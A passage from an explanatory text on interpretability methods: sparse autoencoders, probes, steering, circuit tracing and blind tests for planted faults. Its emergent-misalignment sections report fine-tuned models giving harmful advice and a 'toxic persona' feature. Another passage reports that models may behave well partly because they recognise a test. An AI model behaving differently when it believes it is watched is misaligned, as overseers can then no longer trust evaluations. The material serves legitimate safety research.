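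Suppose that in a mail filter A means "asks for money" and B means "unknown sender". A's latent looks easy to label because it fires only on messages that ask for money. But it does not fire when those messages also come from an unknown sender, and these are probably the ones an inspector cares about most. Researchers call a closely related failure "feature absorption", in which a general latent does not fire where a more specific one has taken over. Because the three arrows cancel, the merged latent points exactly opposite to C, so a researcher who amplified it to strengthen A and B would also suppress C.

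Mergers don't depend on crowding. If A and B are at right angles, their sum has length 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ for a merged latent and 2λ for two separate ones. Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their coefficients also favors merging, because it replaces two active latents with one.

Competition for places in the dictionary limits mergers. Suppose one place is left, λ is 0.1, and a rare feature of strength 1 has no latent yet. Giving the feature a latent replaces an error of 1 with a penalty of 0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. A merged latent for A and B lowers the loss by 0.1 each time that pair occurs, so the merger lowers the total loss more if the pair is more than nine times as common as the rare feature. A bigger dictionary would have room for the rare feature, but also for more mergers.

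### When training finds the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied whether an SAE can recover a model's true features. They assumed that activations are sums of feature directions arranged in opposite pairs or polygons, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they left out the sparsity penalty. They conclude that a dictionary of the true directions gives the lowest loss but can still produce badly wrong coefficients. One of their examples uses the triangle. With A at 0.7, B at 0.5 and C at 0.3, the readings are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so after the cut-off the SAE shows only a weak A.

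If features are so rare that two are almost never on together, they don't interfere, and the true directions recover every feature exactly. Cui and colleagues also state that no other dictionary does as well when there are as many latents as features. This seems too strong, because if a model stores four features in two activations as two opposite pairs, the upright dictionary from the earlier example matches the features, but the one turned by 45 degrees rebuilds every activation equally well. The true directions do better only if the loss or the design favours few, small coefficients, and that preference also favours merging features that occur together.

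To test recovery in practice, Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic data from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, switched on about 20 at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on the sums. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data, though nobody knows these numbers for a real model. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would normally consider fairly good, but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

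They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

This test was hard because the SAEs had few activations to work with. By the compressed-sensing rule mentioned earlier, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 requires about 20 × log(160), or roughly 100, activations, multiplied by some constant. These SAEs had exactly 100, while real layers have thousands. But the test was also easy in one way, because the features occurred independently, so there were no frequently co-occurring pairs to merge. TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features also shows that the activations contained the information needed to find the features.

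Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against them. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs they trained to keep their directions near their random starting points.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
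| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, the researchers replaced the values of some latents for "Paris" with their values for another city, such as "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

The "near random" directions could still move substantially towards real features. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Within that limit, it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, but detection barely changed, with both kinds of SAE at 0.70 in one setting.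 So some of these measures do reflect learning, but a high score for detecting concepts with a single latent is poor evidence that the dictionary has found the model's features, because with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE could miss many features and still be useful. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations to detect one property. A probe can use any activation, including those that correlate with the right answer only by coincidence in the training examples. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful SAE latents should have fewer such coincidences to learn, so we might expect it to do better when examples are scarce or misleading.

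Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

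They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they selected the best method on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with the SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without. With plenty of clean data, they selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without the SAE candidates. Adding SAEs also didn't improve average performance with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, or changed the kind of input, an SAE classifier did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression.

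One failure resembles the shortcuts in the training experiments. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English passages it was based on, but it did not indicate that the latent might fail in other languages.

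Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. Their SAE classifiers beat the standard classifiers on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of a text. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the standard classifiers still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could also draw on the whole text.

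Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested the method on the safety task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained on harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, some wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They then tested on 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

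A linear probe had a near-perfect AUC of 0.999 on the new examples. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new examples, where the team had expected SAEs to do better. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. Some of the problem came from information the SAE had discarded, since a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations had an AUC up to 0.048 lower on the new examples.

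The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being, partly because other groups had found negative results for steering and for removing knowledge from models, and because the known successes mostly concerned rather special tasks. Smith and colleagues speculate that the field had over-invested in the method, but they kept it as one of their tools. They also admit that the harmful-intent result is hard to interpret, because "harmful intent" may be a vague mixture that depends on who labels the examples. Even a perfect dictionary might then have no small set of latents for it.

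Tests of steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, gave similar results. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents for each of four layers in two Gemma models. They tested how well each method could detect a concept in text and, separately, make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave zero overall.

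| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations for texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. It needs labelled examples, but 144 per concept were enough for it to beat SAEs at both tasks.

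For detection, much of the SAEs' poor performance came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples instead of the published labels, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. A classifier that just counted words did nearly as well. This change did not improve steering.

### Better labels, new variants and unknown features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They labelled latents with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent that fires on most posts with the tag "baseball" and on few others gets the label "baseball". After removing rare tags and latents with little sign of an effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 sites and tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several sites,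 steering scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting.

This shows that some latents are much better for steering than AxBench suggested. It is weaker evidence about a typical latent, because the 50 matches came from a dictionary of about 131,000. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen used AxBench's published LoRA score, which was for different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well. They regard steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking a label than for running a product. If amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the texts used to find it.

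The evidence is mixed on whether newer designs have overcome the faults of the old ones, as some defenders claim. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement in detection that was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues thought one of them, Matryoshka, had made real progress against absorption. But in the 2026 experiment with invented features of unequal frequency, Matryoshka was among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features, while the older TopK did best.

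Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to activations that seem to mix many features. On a small language model, this raised the average interpretability score by about 3.8 percentage points. A gain of this size on this kind of measure doesn't establish that a dictionary is closer to the model's true features, because an ordinary SAE beat one with near-random directions by only 3 points on a similar score. The two results come from different models, so the comparison is inexact.

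The most important reply is that these comparisons set the wrong task. A probe or a difference in means needs someone to name the concept first, while an SAE can find things that nobody thought to look for. This happened in Smith and colleagues' own experiment, where one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this and other differences in format before running the comparison, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result.

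Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two surprisingly well, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. But a flaw is easier to find the second time, and a probe gives only one direction to examine, while an SAE's dictionary separates several cues. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. If most neurons have one main meaning, as Cammarata argues, browsing neurons might also reveal such cues, without a second network.

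Both discoveries concerned cues that were common in the data. Safety researchers would most like to discover rare ones, such as a harmful rule that a model applies only in unusual circumstances, and the 2026 results are least encouraging for these. In the experiment with unequal frequencies, the most common features were on in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. If each SAE recovered features strictly in order from most to least common, TopK would have stopped at those on in about one input in 1,100, and the other three at about one in 35. The exact limits would be different in a real model with more training data. But the loss would still be an average, so an SAE can reach a very good score without a latent for a rule that applies to one request in a million.

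## Changing a model's internals to find out why it gave an unwanted answer

Even when a neuron or a latent clearly matches some cue, the model may not be using it. Suppose an inspector of the mail filter finds an activation that is high for messages sent at night and for nearly all the real mail that the filter throws away. The filter may be throwing these messages away because of the hour, or because of something else they share, such as a Singapore address in the signature. If every weight leading out of the activation is zero, the output cannot depend on it. To test whether the activation affects the output, the inspector has to change it, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see whether the filter still throws the messages away.

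### Removing, replacing and amplifying

The three usual interventions are versions of one calculation. Let h be the list of activations, d the direction of a feature, with length 1, and r the feature's reading, calculated as in the triangle example. To change the reading to a new value r′, the researcher computes

h′ = h + (r′ − r)d

and passes h′ to the next layer instead of h. With h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the reading is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2.

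| Intervention | New reading | New activations |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Replace its reading with the one from another input, here 0.5 | 0.5 | (1.1, −0.2) |
| Amplify it to twice its strength | 4 | (3.2, 2.6) |

Setting an activation to zero is not always a neutral way to remove it. If the activation is normally around 5, a zero gives the next layer a very unusual signal, so some researchers use the activation's average instead. In the staircase network, q averages 0.25 over the four cases. With both switches up, setting q to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, and setting it to 0.25 changes the output to 1.5, so the choice of replacement value affects how important the neuron seems.

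Replacement uses a value that the network produced on another input, one that differs only in the feature being studied. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly answers "No" when a customer asks to return a kettle bought in a sale, but answers correctly when the question doesn't mention the sale. A researcher suspects that one activation causes the error, and copies its value from each run into the other.

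| Run | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|
| Sale question, unchanged | 80% |
| Ordinary question, unchanged | 5% |
| Sale question, with the activation from the ordinary question | 35% |
| Ordinary question, with the activation from the sale question | 20% |
| Sale question, with an unrelated activation from the ordinary question | 79% |

The activation clearly matters, since copying an unrelated one does almost nothing. Measuring how much it matters is harder. Copying it into the sale question closes 45 of the 75 percentage points between the two unchanged runs, or 60% of the gap, while copying it the other way closes only 20%. But many researchers prefer log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are closer to the scores a model computes before it turns them into probabilities. On that scale the figures are 46% and 36%, so most of the apparent difference between the two directions came from the choice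 of scale.

Amplifying a feature shows only whether it can produce the behaviour. A direction that makes the chatbot say "No" to everything when amplified would also make it refuse refunds, even if it had played no part in the original mistake.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

To run the kettle test, a researcher must first guess which of a large model's millions of activations to copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic developed to generate such guesses. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of the steps that led from one prompt to one output.

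The first step is to train a more readable stand-in for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. But it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so it can replace the neurons. The original model with the transcoder in place of its neurons is called the replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features.

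The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts, which left out those with the most obvious continuations. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in at each layer and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where in the text it takes information from. The result matches the original's output exactly, but this doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because even a useless one would match once its errors were added back.

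With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier ones. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 1.5 contributes 3. If another contributes −2, the total is 1. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features accounted for all the influence. With 55 nodes the score was 0.70, and with 27 it was 0.58. People then group the remaining features by hand.

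A graph describes the replacement model, so its findings need to be tested in the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use an intermediate step for the state, although the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

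An addition problem shows how easy it is to read too much into a successful test. For 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the idea of two separate paths, but not the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit, which Ameisen and colleagues themselves warn against.

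Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. In a broader check of the smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence estimated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. But when they made the same change in the original model and in its stand-in, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers.

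Some of the method's failures have a known cause. In one case, Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. In the graph, "B" traced back to a feature that marks the correct option, but the graph didn't show how the model had identified that option, because this happens in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. In another case, a user scrambled the letters of a request for malicious software, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to them. Safety researchers most need explanations for unusual inputs like this one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version of the method for open models, so other groups can now look for such failures themselves.

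### How a half-familiar name leads to an invented answer

The most useful published case concerns hallucination. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. They used the graph to trace this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active whenever a user is talking to the assistant, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further activate the "can't answer" features.

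The same question about Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model says "Basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers amplified the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical".

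They then looked at a mistake the model had made without their intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-name features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

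Some invented numbers show how even weak recognition of a name can turn off the "can't answer" features. Suppose the default gives these features an input of 3, and they turn off when their total input falls below zero. Jordan's name contributes −5 and Karpathy's −3.5, so either name turns them off. Batkin's name contributes nothing, so they stay on at 3. In Karpathy's case, answering still requires a title, but nothing in this step checks whether the model has one. The model then produces a plausible title from the information it does have, which is that Karpathy works on deep learning.

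Treating a familiar name as a sign of a known answer is another shortcut. It usually works, but it fails when someone asks an obscure question about a familiar person. Similarly, in the experiment with invented surnames, an association made the model confident about people who were not in its training data.

This explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan did not make the model decline to answer, so those features are not sufficient on their own. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. It is also impossible to tell from one invented citation what share of hallucinations arises this way.

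### Insecure code and harmful advice

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can cause unwanted answers on subjects that the examples never mention. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models wrote insecure code, but they also became toxic and gave harmful answers to general questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

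Two control conditions help explain the misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational did not become misaligned either. The second result is more surprising, because those models also learned to write insecure code. The effect seems to depend on whether the answers in the training examples would harm an unsuspecting user or help someone who had asked to see a security hole.

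At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Besides the code, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on one kind of answer, they gave it 44 test prompts, including one that asked what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

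When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned on the test prompts? |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice, in any of the eight subjects | Yes, to a similar degree in each |
| Insecure code | Yes, but less |
| Correct advice or secure code | No |
| Health advice, 25% of it subtly wrong | Yes, mildly |
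| Code, 75% of it insecure | Yes, mildly |

The rates vary widely with the model and the scoring. The highest rate Wang and colleagues cite from related work is 40%, for models with as few as 14 billion parameters that still answered coherently 99% of the time.

One possible explanation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. The OpenAI researchers tested this on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its responses counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

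They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate responses. This rules out another explanation. The 6,000 wrong answers came from a model that had been told to answer wrongly, and fine-tuning might have passed on that model's manner along with its errors. A reward is only a number for each response and carries far less information. That so little information is enough suggests that training activated something the model already contained. (Here safety training did offer some protection, since versions without it became much more misaligned.)

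### A feature for a bad character

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation on the test prompts had risen most. They then amplified each one in the original GPT-4o, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of responses became incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

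The most powerful of the ten latents is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and pushing the activations in the opposite direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The increase in this latent's activation was enough to separate the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones without error. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm. References to taking on a character, such as a "bad boy persona", also sometimes appeared in the retrained o3-mini's written reasoning.

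This suggests how fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject can change a model's answers on others. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people and characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice lowers the loss if the model starts to answer as a malicious character would, and its answers on other subjects then reflect that character's opinions too. "Give bad advice about cars" and "answer like a villain" fit the training examples equally well, so this is another case of underspecification. It also explains the result of the educational control, because a teacher who demonstrates a security hole isn't malicious.

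Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. By steering single features, they raised misalignment in normal models to as much as 62% and lowered it almost to normal in misaligned ones. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Showing that such stories create the features, rather than just being associated with them, would require training a model without the stories.

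There is good evidence that the persona feature is one cause of the misalignment. Amplifying it shows that it can cause misalignment. Suppressing it provides weaker evidence, because pushing any model away from toxic speech might make its answers milder, whatever had made them harmful. But the feature also became more active during fine-tuning on many different datasets, without being amplified directly, which would not be expected if suppressing it only made answers milder in general. The feature is not the only cause, since amplifying it led to more recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, while amplifying one of the sarcasm latents did. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviour matched that of any single latent.

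Further training quickly reversed most of the damage. After 35 steps, each on four examples of secure code, a model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned responses 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment while removing less of what the model had learned from the insecure code.

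The toxic persona latent also served as an early warning, since it had already risen substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. This is a better result for sparse autoencoders than most of the comparisons in the previous section, and Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with one than with simpler methods. They also describe the case as fairly easy, because they knew which behaviour they were looking for, it was common, and a short round of fine-tuning on a single subject had caused it.

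### Concepts that a model could put into words

A transcoder or a sparse autoencoder has to learn a dictionary before anyone can label it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced to a wider public in July, takes the dictionary from the model's own vocabulary instead. For each token, the researchers find a direction that makes the model more likely to write that token, either next or later on. To do so, they calculate how a small nudge to a layer's activations would change the activations in the last layer, and average this over a thousand prompts:

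J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying J by the weights that turn the last layer into token scores gives one direction per token. The averaging picks out concepts that a model could express if the occasion arose, rather than words it is about to write in a particular text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The "spider" direction is active in the model's middle layers, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions (strengths of 4 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 4) and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

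On 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, the swap made the corresponding new answer the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts, such as the animals, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, such as the numbers. If the "ant" swap had worked only because the "ant" direction contained some "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

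These directions make up a small part of what the model represents. The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the new method, then split it into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on just 6% when the researchers prevented the verbalizable part from changing as a result. Explained variance, the usual measure of a sparse autoencoder's quality, may therefore have little to do with which activations determine an answer.

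Another experiment shows that a matching activation isn't necessarily a cause, because the same activation can determine a model's answer in one task and make no difference in another. Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" was among the active directions whatever the task. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" activation with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when told to, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

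By contrast, when the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no line length appeared among the active directions. Numbers appeared only when a question required the count. An inspector who reads only the verbalizable part might therefore miss a harmful rule that a model applies in this automatic way.

The method has some direct use for safety. During behavioural tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes became active in the models, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour not otherwise seen. A model may therefore give good answers in a test partly because it recognises the test. The Hugging Face post *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

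### Networks trained to have fewer connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are easier to isolate. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks came from such models, called weight-sparse transformers because most of their weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares these models with ordinary, dense ones that predict text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers cut both kinds of model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers deleted only a circuit's nodes, performance dropped severely, as it had with the quotation-mark circuit, so the rest of the network could not do the task without them.

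*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in a small dense model. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

According to the same paper, weight-sparse models keep only some of their ability to model language. A sparse network must be much larger than a dense one to match its performance, and the zeros scattered among its weights save little computation because ordinary chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers. For now, this makes sparse models better suited to research than to products.

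OpenAI's researchers propose a way to apply the method to existing models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's, so that a mixture of layers from both still predicts text well. A researcher could then find a feature in the sparse model and change it in the dense one. But as with Anthropic's replacement model, the sparse copy might compute the same activations in a different way.

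### How interventions can mislead

Removing one part of a network can cause another part to compensate for it. Suppose a network has a main neuron, m, which is 1 when a cue is present, and a backup, b = max(0, cue − m), and its output is m + b. When the cue is present (cue = 1), m is 1 and b is 0, so m produces the whole output. If a researcher sets m to 0, b becomes 1 and the output stays the same, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that m does nothing.

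Haiku's known-name circuit has a similar structure, since removing the known-name features switches on the "can't answer" features they were suppressing. By default, an attribution graph would not show such a backup, because it includes only active features. One solution is to hold the backup b at its original value while removing m, which correctly lowers the output to 0. Ameisen and colleagues do something similar when they keep attention patterns fixed during an intervention. Holding other parts fixed isolates what the removed part contributed, but it no longer predicts what would happen if someone deleted that part from a working model.

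An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the staircase network, q is 1 only when both switches are up, and then p is 2. If a researcher sets q to 1 with a single switch up, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which means neither lit nor dark. The researcher learns nothing from this about how the lamp works. In language models, this is a particular risk when the change is large, as it was in the experiments on known names. Copying values from a real run reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model that has California features active while reading about Dallas is also in an unusual state. An effect is much better evidence if it appears at normal strengths and a random change of the same size does not produce it.

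Researchers also have many interventions to choose from, and choosing the one with the largest effect tends to exaggerate how strong a cause is. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The OpenAI team picked its ten latents for their effect on the same 44 prompts that it used to measure misalignment. Both are reasonable ways to find a cause, but researchers should measure the size of its effect on prompts they didn't use to choose the intervention.

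Finally, a circuit that explains one prompt may not explain another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. A researcher who had studied a single prompt might have labelled one of these features "say 'during'" and expected it to be active whenever Haiku produced that word.

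Repeating an intervention on many cases and reporting how often it works guards against generalizing from a single success. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, exchanging France for China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave, as intended. Over 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, the intervention succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, so someone who had tried only France and China would have overestimated how general the mechanism was.

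## Blind tests: can people and tools find a planted fault?

In a blind test, one group trains a fault into a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. The success rate shows how useful the searchers' tools are. The searchers are in the position of an inspector who receives an unfamiliar model and may not know whether it has a fault at all. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, already knew which behaviour they had to explain when they traced harmful advice to a persona feature.

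The discovery rate should be compared with a baseline. Suppose a company plants the night-time rule in a mail filter and gives the filter to 40 inspectors, half of whom have a tool that highlights the most influential parts of each message. If 12 of the 20 with the tool find the rule and 9 of the 20 without it do too, the tool has added only about three discoveries. If 5 of 20 inspectors who use the tool on a filter without the rule also report finding it, some of the 12 may have been guessing. A convincing test therefore includes inspectors without the tool and models without the fault, but not every published test has both.

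### Heat maps and dog breeds

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut that nobody has warned them about. They trained image models on pictures with a misleading cue: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one task, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures that lacked it and measured how often the model switched to the answer linked to the cue. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

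They tried three kinds of explanation. A heat map colours each part of a picture by its relevance to the model's answer. A concept score measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user named, such as stripes. An influence ranking lists the training examples that affected the answer most.

In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, looked at models that identify dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups had heard about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings.

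| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
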